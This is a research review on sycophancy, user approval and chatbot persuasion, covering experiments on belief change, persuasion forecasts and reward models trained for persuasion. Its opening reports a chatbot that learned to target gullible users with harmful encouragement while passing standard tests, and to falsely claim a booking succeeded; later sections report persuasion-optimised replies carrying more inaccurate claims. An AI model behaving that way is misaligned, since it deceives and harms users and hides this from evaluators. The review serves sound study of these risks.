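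In the therapy setting, the researchers then made only 2% of the users gullible enough to reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users and encourage them harmfully, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity detected no difference between it and the original chatbot.

Filtering the training data helped only sometimes. In a setting where a booking system failed, the chatbot first learned to claim that it had booked the ticket. When another model removed such lies from the training data, the chatbot learned to talk users out of the trip.

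None of these users were real, and the researchers designed some of them to reward bad answers, so the experiment shows that training can find and exploit such users if they exist, but not how many there are. Another setting, which the researchers call unrealistic, helps explain the link between approval and persuasion. In it, undecided users asked whether to do something harmful, such as start smoking. Those who did it had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly, so the chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks. It earned approval by changing what users did, rather than by matching what they already believed as it had in the political setting.

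Chatbots can also tailor their answers without further training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a profile of the user directly before the user's message, and inappropriate agreement rose by 6.97 percentage points.

### What happens to readers' beliefs

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments that measured approval and belief together, with 3,285 participants in total. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans rated their support for gun control and their certainty before and after a short conversation. One group talked to GPT-4o without special instructions, another to a version instructed to validate their views, and a third to a version instructed to challenge them.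 A control group chatted about owning dogs and cats.

The second experiment had 1,019 participants and used GPT-5 on three other topics (abortion, immigration and universal healthcare). The third had 1,183 participants and used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini. It split the agreeing and disagreeing chatbots into versions that supplied facts and versions that only validated or disagreed.

Participants preferred the sycophantic chatbots and chose to talk to them. These conversations made their attitudes more extreme and more certain, while conversations with disagreeable chatbots did the opposite. Participants also saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased.

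The third experiment helps explain why people's approval of an answer can differ from how much it changes their beliefs. People enjoyed the sycophantic chatbots mainly because of the validation, but their attitudes became more extreme mainly because of one-sided facts. A supporter of the road charge who reads "You're clearly right, and it's great that you care about this" may like the answer and keep the same opinion. Answer B's seven figures would be more likely to strengthen that opinion. The experiment's results agree with evidence from Hackenburg and colleagues that chatbots persuade largely through the number of facts they supply.

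Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied personal conflicts instead of politics in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. In experiments 2a and 2b, participants imagined being in a dispute that someone had described on a Reddit forum. Reddit users had judged that person to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had sided with that person. Participants read an answer that either affirmed or criticised their behaviour. In experiment 3, people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o. According to the paper's 2025 preprint, one version of GPT-4o was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the reverse.

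The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were after an affirming answer than after a critical one. All the scales ran from 1 to 7.

| Rating | Experiment 2a (804 people) | Experiment 2b (801 people) | Experiment 3 (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the answer | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
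| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

People approved more of the affirming answers in all three experiments, and those who read them felt more justified and less willing to apologise or make amends. In an exploratory analysis of messages written to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received affirmation.

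These differences don't show that agreement hardened anyone's view, because the experiments had no neutral group. In experiment 3, people who had talked to the critical chatbot averaged about 4.2 on whether they were in the right, compared with about 5.2 for those who had talked to the affirming one. Without a baseline, we can't tell whether the affirming chatbot raised people's confidence, the critical one lowered it, or both. Cheng and colleagues say that people often read "neutral" replies as affirming, which makes a good baseline hard to find. Rathje and colleagues did include a control group, and both kinds of chatbot had an effect in their experiments.

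Experiment 2b also changed approval without detectably changing belief. The researchers told some participants that a person had written the answer and others that an AI had, although AI had written all of them. Those who thought a person had written it rated its quality 0.64 points higher, as large a difference as affirmation had made in experiment 2a, and trusted its source more. But the label had no significant effect on how right they felt or how willing they were to repair the conflict, so something that raises approval need not make an answer more persuasive.

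### Liked answers that persuade and disliked answers that inform

Agreement doesn't always strengthen beliefs. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people AI advice on 30 kinds of decision. The AI flattered them and offered more arguments for the option they already favoured than for the alternatives. Yet on average its advice moved their choices away from their initial leanings, contrary to what most experts in an accompanying survey had predicted.

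One possible explanation is that people already know the arguments for their own side. If an answer gives a supporter of a road charge four reasons for it and two against, only the two against may be new to them, so the lopsided answer could still moderate their view. In the experiments by Rathje and colleagues, the chatbots that hardened attitudes were instructed to validate the user and probably offered fewer opposing arguments. The effect of an answer that leans only slightly towards the reader is less clear.

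Agreement does not always raise approval. In an experiment with 224 people, Sun and Wang (2025) found that when a chatbot was already friendly, sycophancy made it seem less authentic and lowered people's trust in it.

An answer can persuade people even if they like it because it says what they already think. In the results on political attitudes, the chatbots that people liked moved them further in the direction they already leaned, and the ones they disliked moved them back towards the middle. The relationship between approval and belief change therefore depends on whether a researcher counts shifts away from the middle or towards it.

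Suppose a sycophantic answer makes readers 5 points more extreme, a critical one makes them 5 points less extreme, and readers prefer the sycophantic one. Approval then correlates with increased extremity, but it doesn't predict persuasiveness, because each answer moves readers 5 points toward the position it argues for. A study that counted only people who switched sides would detect an effect only from the critical answer.

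The same answer can also agree with one reader and challenge another, as Answer B does with a supporter and an opponent of the road charge. A reward model that receives only the question and the answer has no information about the reader's view unless the question reveals it.

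## How well models predict measured belief change

Several research teams have asked language models to predict a reader's response, giving them more information than a reward model gets, such as the reader's initial rating or a whole conversation. Most of these predictions were better than chance, but few were much better. One reason is that people's ratings are so noisy that even a perfect model of the text would often mispredict an individual's rating.

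### Anthropic's arguments and their readers

Two of these efforts use data from *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*, which Anthropic published in April 2024. Participants rated their agreement with a claim from 1 to 7, read an argument for it by a person or a language model, and rated the claim again. Newer Claude models were more persuasive than older ones of the same class. The most persuasive model, Claude 3 Opus, did not differ significantly from the human writers. This does not establish that the two were equally persuasive, although Axios (2024) reported the result as *Anthropic says its AI models are as persuasive as humans*.

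The public dataset has 3,939 records, each with a claim, an argument and one reader's two ratings. The data is convenient for testing predictions because the arguments are fixed texts, so a model can be given everything the reader saw.

Readers of the same argument reacted very differently, however. *Can we predict persuasiveness better than Anthropic*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares 795 pairs of readers who had read the same argument. About 65% of these readers did not change their rating. The two readers in a pair changed their ratings by the same amount 52% of the time, but by chance alone, neither reader would change in 42% of pairs. One reader's change explained only 4.2% of the variation in the other's.

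Collecting such ratings is also expensive, so in *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, Singh, Singla and colleagues (2024) used likes on Twitter instead. They built about 1.6 million pairs from 180 million company tweets. The two tweets in a typical pair were posted by the same account within 45 days of each other and had similar content, but one had clearly more likes. Language models were barely better than chance at identifying the tweet with more likes.

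The study is an early attempt to predict persuasion automatically. It treats the more popular tweet as the more persuasive one, but a like is a form of approval, so the study does not measure belief change.

### The limit that noise sets

A reader's change in belief is the average effect of the answer plus that reader's deviation from the average. A model that sees only the answer can at best predict the average effect. If the average effects of different answers have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points and individual changes have a standard deviation of 22, a perfect prediction of the average effects would correlate with individual changes at only 3/22, or about 0.14.

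A score can therefore barely predict individual shifts and still rank answers well. In this example, a score that correlated at 0.10 with individual shifts would correlate at 0.73 with the answers' average effects. If those effects follow a bell curve, the highest-scoring of 16 answers would be about 3.9 percentage points more persuasive than a typical answer, compared with 5.3 points if the score were perfect.

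Researchers can reduce the noise by averaging over readers. With 100 readers per answer, a perfect forecast would correlate at 0.81 with the measured averages.

Anthropic's data suggest a limit above 0.14. Belief changes in two readers of the same argument correlate at about 0.2 (the square root of 4.2%), so the argument and its claim account for about a fifth of the variation in readers' changes. A perfect forecast of each argument's average effect would then correlate with individual changes at about 0.45, the square root of 0.2. But the arguments concern many different claims, and readers can probably change their beliefs more on some claims than on others. Answers to a single question should differ less in their effects, so the limit for a reward model that compares them is probably lower.

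Noise also makes it expensive to find out which of two answers persuades more. A common rule of thumb for the number of readers that each answer needs is

n = 16σ²/δ²

where σ is the standard deviation of individual shifts and δ is the true difference between the answers' average effects. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With σ = 22 and δ = 2, each answer needs about 1,900 readers. The two road-charge answers, whose effects differ by 7 points, would need only about 160 each.

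### Predicting the final rating is easier than predicting the change

In *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies*, Labruna, Modzelewski and colleagues (2026) used two language models, Gemma 3 12B and OpenAI's o3, to predict readers' final ratings in Anthropic's data from the claim, the argument and the reader's initial rating. At first the models always predicted a rise, however weak the argument was. Telling them that the rating could also fall fixed this and lowered the typical error from 1.55 points to 1.44.

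Both figures are averages of two very different results. With the better instructions, o3 had a typical error of about 1.0, while Gemma's was 1.9. Gemma's predictions were slightly worse than guessing the average final rating for every reader, even though it had each reader's initial rating.

The researchers then trained a small neural network on 2,757 of the records. A language model first scored each argument on six persuasion strategies, such as attacking someone's reputation or oversimplifying the issue. The network combined these scores with the initial rating to predict the final one. Its typical error was 0.82 points, and it explained 81% of the variation in final ratings.

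The 81% figure is weak evidence that the network can predict belief change. Someone who strongly agreed with a claim before reading an argument will usually agree with it afterwards, so the initial rating alone would explain much of the variation in final ratings. The network predicted the exact final rating for 46% of readers. Predicting that no one would change their rating would have been right for about 65% of the readers in the LessWrong analysis.

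The comparison is a little unfair to the network, because the two figures come from different subsets of the data and the network was probably trained to be close rather than exactly right. But the simple rule of predicting no change for everyone could also do well on typical error. If 65% of readers kept the same rating, 30% moved by one point and 5% moved by two, the rule's typical error would be 0.71, lower than the network's. Labruna and colleagues did not report how well this rule does on their data, or how well the initial rating works as a predictor without the strategy scores. The network was also trained on thousands of examples while the two language models were given none, so its lead over them doesn't show that the strategy scores helped.

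The researchers also tried to predict how much money people gave to charity after a conversation with a human persuader. They gave the models only the persuader's messages. Their network reduced the typical error from $102 to under $5, mainly because the language models had greatly overestimated donations. The network still did slightly worse than guessing the average donation every time. The test had only 153 conversations, and a few unusually large gifts could have greatly affected the result.

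### Forecasts from whole conversations

*The Hidden Puppet Master* tested forecasts of belief change, using conversations between 1,035 people and GPT-4o. Each participant chose a question they might ask a chatbot, such as whether to start investing, and discussed it for five to ten turns. In four of the six versions of the experiment, the chatbot had a hidden aim that was either harmful or meant to benefit the user. Before and after the conversation, participants rated a related statement, such as that investing more money is generally beneficial even when the risk is high.

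The median shift in belief was close to zero, but the standard deviation was about 22 points, so some participants' beliefs changed a great deal.

Four language models then read each conversation, the statement and the participant's initial rating, and predicted the final rating. The table compares their predicted shifts with the actual ones. A positive average error means that a model overestimated the final ratings on average.

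| Model | Correlation with actual shifts | Typical error (points) | Average error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 20.0 | −1.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 21.9 | +2.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.41 | 21.3 | +2.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.38 | 21.3 | −0.1 |

These correlations are moderate, but the typical errors are barely smaller than they would be if every participant were predicted to shift by the average amount. That simple forecast would have a typical error of about 22 points, the standard deviation of the shifts. Llama's forecasts were hardly more accurate, despite their correlation of 0.44. They seem to have ranked people roughly correctly but got the size of the shifts wrong.

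The researchers say that GPT-4o under-predicts belief change and that Gemini and Llama over-predict it. They suggest that GPT-4o treats people's beliefs as more stable than they are. But the average error can't show this, because errors on rises and falls cancel out. A model that predicted +30 and −30 for two people who actually moved by +10 and −10 would have an average error of zero.

The models also had far more information than a reward model gets from an answer, because the transcripts included the participants' own messages. If a participant writes "OK, I'll open an account tonight", their final rating is easy to predict.

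The initial rating also helps predict the shift, because someone who starts at 95 can rise by at most 5 points but can fall by 95, and extreme ratings tend to drift back towards the middle. If ratings vary equally before and after a conversation, the correlation between initial ratings and shifts is minus the standard deviation of the shifts divided by twice the standard deviation of the initial ratings. With shifts that have a standard deviation of 22 and an invented figure of 28 for the initial ratings, the correlation would be −22/56, or −0.39. A forecaster who ignored the conversation and predicted that everyone would drift towards the middle could therefore reach 0.39, about as high as DeepSeek. *The Hidden Puppet Master* reports no forecast from the initial rating alone, so it's unclear how much the conversations improved the models' predictions.

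Adding each participant's age, personality, values and other details did not consistently improve the models' predictions. GPT-4o, Llama and Gemini predicted belief shifts about as well as before, and only DeepSeek clearly improved, from 0.38 to 0.42.

The models predicted belief change best when the chatbot had a harmful aim and tailored its messages to the participant, with GPT-4o reaching a correlation of 0.54. They did worst when the chatbot tailored its messages but had a beneficial aim, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.34. The researchers suggest that persuasion is easier to interpret when it is more overt. However, for three of the four models, the size of the errors did not differ significantly across the six versions of the experiment, so the pattern may be partly due to chance.

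GPT-4o also scored the same conversations using prompts from four earlier projects for detecting things such as deception, manipulation and persuasion. Eight of the nine scores did not correlate significantly with how much participants' beliefs shifted, so detecting a manipulative tactic is evidently different from predicting whether it works. The ninth, a 1-to-5 rating of overall persuasiveness, correlated at 0.14.

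### Which reply changed the poster's mind

A reward model mostly needs to rank answers to the same question, and ChangeMyView provides data for testing this. Labruna and colleagues used pairs of replies to the same post, only one of which had earned a delta from the original poster. A language model scored each reply from 1 to 10, and the researchers counted how often the successful reply scored higher.

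Given only the replies, the models picked the successful one in 54% to 57% of the 807 test pairs. Adding the original post raised this to 59% to 62%, presumably because it included what the reader believed and why. With the six strategy scores and a trained network, accuracy was 61% to 65%. Asking a model to compare the two replies directly worked badly because the models tended to pick whichever reply came second.

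These results are similar to the 58% that O'Keefe found when he used people's ratings to choose between campaign messages. Noise limits these results too, because each pair reflects a single poster's reaction, and some of the unsuccessful replies might have persuaded most other people with the same opinion.

In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) used the same forum to test eight models, including the much newer GPT-5.5. They matched successful and unsuccessful replies to form 3,016 pairs, but asked the models to say yes or no to whether each reply, taken separately, would change the poster's mind. Cohen's kappa, which measures how well the models' answers agreed with the actual outcomes (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), ranged from 0.08 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.18 for GPT-5.5. Since half of the replies had succeeded, a kappa of 0.18 means GPT-5.5 was right 59% of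 the time.

In this first test, the models played the part of the poster. Some accepted too many arguments and others too few. When the researchers asked the models to judge as outside observers, all eight rejected successful arguments more often than they accepted unsuccessful ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite changed the most. As the poster, it wrongly accepted arguments in 37.6% of all judgments and wrongly rejected them in 8.0%. As an observer, it wrongly accepted them in 8.6% and wrongly rejected them in 38.2%.

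Predicting that most arguments will fail may be sensible, because successful replies are probably much rarer on the forum than in this sample. This bias also matters less when a model only has to rank answers, because underestimating them all by the same amount doesn't change their order. That may partly explain why Labruna and colleagues got somewhat better results from comparing scores.

A model that rewards the wrong features would rank answers badly. Chen, Chen and Li found that longer replies and replies with links did better with both people and models. But people were more often persuaded by replies whose vocabulary differed from that of the original post, while replies with similar vocabulary did better with the models. Definitive words such as "certainly" were associated with success among people but had no clear relationship with the models' judgments.

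The models also agreed with one another considerably more than they agreed with people. Averaging several models' predictions would remove only some of the error, because the models share many mistakes.

### Simulated readers

Researchers can have a model play the reader for a whole conversation instead of asking it for a forecast. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) first collected data on how real readers' beliefs change. GPT-5 argued with people about claims such as "Social media are making people stupid", and participants rated the claim after each of its messages. Some 44 participants barely changed their ratings, ending about 4 points closer to GPT-5's position on average. Another 40 ended about 44 points closer, mostly because of large early shifts that later partly reversed.

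The researchers then built a simulated reader whose beliefs form a Bayesian network, which represents how the probability of one belief depends on others. For instance, a reader who believes that short videos reduce attention spans is more likely to think social media are making people stupid. A language model splits each message the reader receives into separate points and judges which beliefs each point supports or undermines. The program then adjusts the probabilities of those beliefs, and a language model writes the reader's reply.

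GPT-5.4 scored how human the conversations and ratings looked on a scale from 0 to 100. It gave the Bayesian simulated reader 81, real people 80, and an ordinary language model playing a reader 65. A conversation can look human without matching what any particular person would do, so Moore and colleagues also compared simulated readers with real people who had started with similar beliefs, using data from 76 people on one claim. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.143 for the Bayesian reader, 0.145 for the ordinary language model, and 0.151 for predictions based on other people. The researchers call this a pilot signal because the differences are small.

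Even the last figure isn't evidence that the models understand people better than people do. Two people with the same starting beliefs can react differently, so one person's reaction is a noisy predictor of another's. A good forecast of the average reaction should easily be more accurate.

The ordinary language models also had odd weaknesses when used to simulate readers. One version, whose instructions described the belief network, moved by 92 points when GPT-5 argued that felons should regain the right to vote. When the same simulated reader started out strongly in favour, GPT-5's arguments against the idea had no effect.

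Moore and colleagues also tried a persuader that only repeated "This proposition is true" or "This proposition is false", followed by the claim. It moved the two ordinary simulated readers further than GPT-5's arguments did, by about 8 and 10 points. In a separate contest with five advanced models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, the repeater came second with one of these readers, first with the other, and last with the Bayesian reader.

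No human participants talked to the repeater, so it is a reasonable but untested assumption that it wouldn't persuade real people. If that's correct, a developer who trained a chatbot to persuade ordinary simulated readers could end up with one that just repeats itself.

### No direct test of ordinary reward scores

No published study seems to score ordinary chatbot answers with an ordinary preference model and correlate the scores with measured belief change. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes live conversations in which researchers used a persuasion reward model and measured opinions against a control group. But that model was trained to predict persuasion, so the research doesn't show whether a model trained on preferences predicts it too.

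The existing forecasts are only indirect evidence about reward scores. The researchers asked language models to predict persuasion rather than approval, and usually told them what the reader believed. Most of the texts were also written to change someone's mind.

GPT-4o's rating of overall persuasiveness in *The Hidden Puppet Master* may be the closest match to a reward score, because it is a single number for each conversation. The rating had a correlation of 0.14 with the size of the belief shift in either direction, so a participant who moved away from the chatbot's position would still count as persuaded.

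A direct test would be affordable if researchers pooled the results from many questions. They could take 100 questions, choose two answers to each that argue for the same side, and have 50 people read each answer. This would require 10,000 readings, or 2,000 people who each read one answer to each of five questions. If average effects and individual shifts varied as in the earlier example, with standard deviations of 3 and 22 points, 50 readers per answer would be far too few to show which answer was more persuasive in most pairs. But across all 100 questions, the study would have about an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.4 between the difference in reward scores and the difference in average effects.

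Both answers need to argue for the same side because a reward score doesn't show which side an answer supports. A preference model could give high scores both to an answer supporting the road charge and to one opposing it, although they would move readers in opposite directions. Answers that take no side are harder to include. Researchers could measure how far these answers move readers in either direction, but random noise would make even an answer with no effect appear to move readers a little. They would have to subtract the movement expected from noise alone, which they could estimate from a control group.

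## Reward models trained on belief change

Nobody seems to have tested whether an ordinary reward score predicts belief change, but Hackenburg and colleagues tested a score designed to predict it. In their 2025 study of political persuasion, they trained a reward model on records of how people's opinions changed, then used it to choose what chatbots said to new people. If the chosen replies persuade more than unselected ones, the score must predict persuasiveness to some extent.

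The study's three experiments ran from December 2024 to May 2025. UK adults rated their agreement with a political stance from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models, and rated it again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The models argued for 707 stances in total, and conversations lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average. In all, 42,357 different people took part, many of them more than once, which brings the study's participant count to 76,977.

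All the models had instructions to persuade, in one of eight versions picked at random for each conversation. One version was to present facts and evidence, another was to tell stories, and the most basic was only to be as persuasive as possible.

### How the persuasion reward model works

The persuasion reward model was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers trained further on 56,283 conversations from the first experiment and their outcomes. It learned to predict from the beginning of a conversation how persuasive the whole conversation would be.

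The second and third experiments used best-of-n selection at every turn. The chatbot wrote 12 candidate replies in the second experiment and 20 in the third, and the participant saw the one with the highest predicted effect.

This reward model also had more information about the participant than an ordinary one usually gets. By the fourth turn, it had several of the participant's messages. In about half of the conversations, it also had the participant's initial rating, their reasons for it, and details such as age and party.

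These personal details helped a little at most. In the second experiment, when the reward model chose replies for open models (those that outsiders can download and train), the details raised persuasiveness by about 0.9 percentage points. In the third, which used commercial models, the difference was 0.35 points and could easily be due to chance. Across all the ways of tailoring conversations that the researchers tried, the average gain was 0.43 points.

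The researchers compared the reward model with a simpler method, supervised fine-tuning, which trains a chatbot to imitate examples. They used 9,270 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment.

### Selection worked better than imitation

The table shows how far each chatbot moved people's opinions compared with the control group, in percentage points.

| Experiment and chatbot | Without the reward model | With the reward model | Difference |
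|---|---|---|---|
| Second: Llama 3.1 8B | 5.93 | 8.97 | +3.04 |
| Second: Llama 3.1 8B, after imitation training | 6.72 | 9.07 | +2.35 |
| Second: Llama 3.1 405B | 7.64 | 9.76 | +2.12 |
| Second: Llama 3.1 405B, after imitation training | 7.81 | 9.93 | +2.12 |
| Second: GPT-3.5 | 8.38 | 8.09 | −0.29 |
| Second: GPT-4o (August 2024) | 8.55 | 8.40 | −0.15 |
| Second: GPT-4.5 | 11.44 | 11.50 | +0.06 |
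| Third: GPT-4o (August 2024) | 8.62 | 8.89 | +0.27 |
| Third: Grok 3 | 9.05 | 9.66 | +0.61 |
| Third: GPT-4.5 | 10.51 | 11.78 | +1.27 |
| Third: GPT-4o (March 2025) | 11.76 | 12.74 | +0.98 |

The reward model made the open Llama models 2.32 points more persuasive on average (95% confidence interval 1.89 to 2.75). The smaller one, with 8 billion parameters, became about as persuasive as the August 2024 release of GPT-4o. The study's headline figure, a 51% increase in persuasiveness from this kind of training, comes from the smaller Llama's gain.

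Imitation added only 0.26 points, and the interval around that estimate (−0.17 to 0.69) includes zero. A small gain is not very surprising, because a conversation's outcome depends mostly on the person. Suppose that the average effects of conversations have a standard deviation of 3 points and that individual shifts have a standard deviation of 22, as in the earlier example. People in the most persuasive sixth of conversations would have shifted by about 33 points more than average, mostly because of luck and because some of them were easy to persuade. If other people had the same conversations, they would shift by only about 0.6 points more than average, so even perfect imitation would gain only that much.

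The reward model is affected by the same noise, but it learned from failures as well as successes. It could also apply what it learned at every turn of a conversation.

For commercial models, the average difference was −0.08 points in the second experiment (−1.05 to 0.88) and 0.80 in the third (0.33 to 1.26). These results don't really conflict, because the comparison involved about 4,000 participants in the second experiment and about 18,000 in the third, so the second could easily have missed a gain of 0.8 points. The researchers combined the two results, giving more weight to the more precise one, and estimate an average gain of 0.63 points.

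### Why commercial models gained less

If all 12 candidates make the same three points about road charges in slightly different words, even a perfect reward model can't improve the conversation much.

For a single choice, if scores and true effects follow bell curves, the expected gain over a random candidate is

gain = e(n) × σ × ρ

where σ is the standard deviation of the candidates' true effects, ρ is the correlation between those effects and the reward scores, and e(n) is how far the best of n random draws from a bell curve lies above the average, in standard deviations. For 12 candidates e(n) is 1.63, and for 20 it is 1.87. Going from 12 candidates to 20 therefore raises the gain by only about 15%, while halving the differences between candidates halves it.

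Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the commercial models produced more uniform replies. Their developers had given them much more post-training, which follows a model's initial training on a huge collection of text. The researchers had given the Llama models only simple post-training on 100,000 general conversations. RLHF could plausibly make replies more uniform, because it concentrates a chatbot's answers on high-scoring ones.

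The results count against two other explanations. In the third experiment, the most persuasive commercial models gained most, whereas they should have gained least if commercial models were already close to the limit of how far people can be persuaded. The August 2024 release of GPT-4o gained almost nothing in either experiment, even though it produced most of the reward model's training conversations, which counts against the explanation that the reward model was bad at judging unfamiliar writing. The estimated gains for individual commercial models are too imprecise to rule out either explanation, though.

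Closer reward scores among a commercial model's candidate replies could mean either that the replies are equally persuasive or that the reward model can't tell which are more persuasive. Showing different candidates to different people and measuring how much the replies' effects vary would be a better check than comparing scores, but it would be expensive.

The design also limited how much the candidate replies differed, because all the replies in a conversation were written under the same instruction. The researchers did this to separate the effect of selection from the effect of the instructions. They expect a reward model to do better when choosing among replies written under different instructions, and the large differences between the instructions support that.

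### Facts and the feeling of having learned something

Chatbots told to present facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.60 points on average, compared with 8.34 for those given the basic instruction. Chatbots told to appeal to people's moral values, or to ask about their views before arguing, moved opinions less than those given the basic instruction.

The researchers then used GPT-4o to count the fact-checkable claims in more than 91,000 conversations, a measure they call information density. On a sample of 198 messages, its counts correlated at 0.87 with those of two professional fact-checkers.

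Instructions that led to more claims also tended to lead to more persuasion. The correlation was 0.77, but with only eight instructions, this estimate is imprecise (95% interval 0.09 to 0.99). Each additional claim was associated with an estimated 0.30 points more persuasion (0.23 to 0.38).

Across all the randomised conditions, including the choice of model and the use of the reward model, information density explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness that these conditions produced. For models with their developers' own post-training, it explained 75%.

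But the number of claims explains little of the reward model's effect. In the Llama models, its selections raised the average number of claims per conversation by 1.15. At 0.30 points per claim, that would add about 0.35 points, less than a sixth of the observed gain. The reward model must also have selected for other things, such as more relevant facts or clearer arguments.

More claims don't always make a model more persuasive. Under all the instructions except the one to present facts, Grok 3 made 13.0 claims per conversation, compared with 2.9 for the August 2024 release of GPT-4o. At 0.30 points per claim, Grok 3 should have been about 3 points more persuasive, but the difference was 0.5 points and not statistically significant.

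Participants also rated how much they agreed with the statement "I feel like I learned a lot", from 0 to 100. Grok scored 66.0 and the older GPT-4o 65.6, so the extra claims barely made people feel better informed. Across the eight instructions, this rating correlated with persuasiveness at 0.90 (0.55 to 1.00), somewhat more strongly than the number of claims did.

This is among the better evidence that a favourable judgement can track belief change. As O'Keefe asked, it compares sets of conversations rather than individual people, and the correlation is far from the roughly zero he found for campaign messages. However, participants gave this rating after stating their final opinion, so some may have said they had learned a lot because they had changed their minds. Feeling informed is also only one reason to like an answer. And the eight instructions produced very different conversations,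 so the rating might not distinguish between 12 similar replies.

The reward model provides a more direct test, because the researchers randomly chose which conversations used it. With the Llama models, using it to select replies raised the rating for learning by 3.28 points. Selecting for belief change therefore also improved people's opinion of the conversation, at least in this respect. Selecting for approval may not increase belief change, because it could favour replies that are pleasant but unpersuasive.

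### The cost in accuracy

The researchers had a version of GPT-4o with web search score the accuracy of 466,769 claims from 0 to 100. About 81% scored above 50, which they counted as accurate. In a sample that professional fact-checkers also scored, the model's scores correlated with the fact-checkers' at 0.84.

The reward model lowered the share of accurate claims in the Llama models by 2.22 percentage points. It had no clear effect on accuracy in the commercial models, where it had a smaller effect on persuasion. Imitation training raised the share of accurate claims in the Llama models by 4.89 points but barely increased persuasion.

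The loss from the reward model is small, but nothing in its training discouraged falsehoods.

The instruction to present facts reduced accuracy much more. The March 2025 release of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time under that instruction and 78% under the others. A model that makes 28 claims in a short conversation may run out of accurate ones.

The researchers also estimated what would happen if someone combined the most persuasive choices of model, instruction and training. They used a statistical model to find the 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive. These conversations moved opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation. They contained 22.5 claims, compared with 5.6, and 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16%.

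Hackenburg and colleagues found no evidence that false claims are more persuasive than true ones, even though an invented fact can fit an argument perfectly. When they told the larger Llama model to use fabricated information, its share of inaccurate claims was 2.51 points higher than under the ordinary instruction to present facts. Its persuasiveness was 0.73 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.157). Across the other conditions, inaccurate claims were also not associated with more persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims.

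They read this as some evidence that inaccuracy is a by-product of producing many claims, not the cause of persuasion. The fabrication test supports this only weakly, because the instruction barely changed what the model said. If 2.5 more claims in every 100 are false, and a typical conversation has perhaps ten claims, only one conversation in four has an additional false claim. Even if false claims were much more persuasive than true ones, the experiment would probably not have detected it.

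### Two releases of GPT-4o

The persuasion reward model shows what training for persuasion can do, but most developers train chatbots to be useful and popular. The study's closest evidence on the effects of training for usefulness and popularity is a comparison of two GPT-4o releases, from August 2024 and March 2025, which the researchers assume are the same size and differ only in post-training. The March release came before the sycophantic update that OpenAI withdrew in April.

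| Measure | August 2024 | March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Instruction to present facts** | | |
| Effect on opinions (pp) | 10.4 | 15.4 |
| Claims per conversation | 10.9 | 27.8 |
| Accurate claims | 84% | 62% |
| "I feel like I learned a lot" (0–100) | 72.5 | 80.3 |
| **Other instructions** | | |
| Effect on opinions (pp) | 8.5 | 11.8 |
| Claims per conversation | 2.9 | 9.4 |
| Accurate claims | 90% | 78% |
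| "I feel like I learned a lot" (0–100) | 65.6 | 70.8 |

The newer release was 3.50 points more persuasive overall, and 3.15 points more persuasive excluding conversations in which the persuasion reward model chose the replies. Its claims were also 12.5 percentage points less accurate.

The gain in persuasiveness between the two releases is large compared with the gain from making models bigger. Across all the models, a tenfold increase in the computing power used for initial training was associated with 1.59 points more persuasion (1.07 to 2.13). At that rate, a hundredfold increase beyond the largest models of the time would add about 3.2 points, roughly the difference between the two releases. That difference also exceeds the 2.32 points that the persuasion reward model added to the Llama models. Ordinary development can evidently change a chatbot's persuasiveness as much as a method designed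 for that purpose.

The comparison can't show that RLHF was responsible, because OpenAI does not disclose how it trained either release. Post-training can include imitation of written examples, rewards for correct answers to maths problems, and rewards based on human preferences. A change in any of these could lead to longer answers with more facts. OpenAI may also have added newer information or made other changes, and the assumption that both releases are the same size rests on outside estimates. To isolate the effect of RLHF, researchers would need two copies of one model that differ only in whether they were trained with it.

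The models in this comparison were also instructed to persuade. Post-training may have made the newer release better at following instructions, which alone could make it more persuasive here without changing how persuasive its ordinary answers are. The newer release made about three times as many claims under the other instructions, which fits a general shift towards fuller answers, but none of these conversations were ordinary requests for help.

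People who talked to the newer release changed their opinions more, felt they had learned more, and received less accurate information. If users like to feel informed, a reward based on their approval could favour all three changes.

### What remained after a month

The researchers asked people from the first experiment for their opinions again a month later. In one set of conversations with GPT-4o, on ten issues, the effect had fallen from 8.8 to 3.2 points, so 36% of it remained. In another set, on several hundred issues, it had fallen from 9.0 to 3.8 points, so 42% remained.

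The study also included people who read a single 200-word message by GPT-4o instead of talking to it. The message's effect on opinions was 6.1 points at first and 3.0 points a month later. By then, the conversation's initial advantage of almost 3 points over the message had practically disappeared.

The follow-up did not include conversations in which the reward model chose the replies, so it is unclear how much of the model's 2.32-point gain would last. The model was trained on ratings that people gave right after a conversation, and its training did not favor arguments that people remember. If the gain from better replies fades like the gain from having a conversation at all, the model's score mostly predicts a temporary effect.

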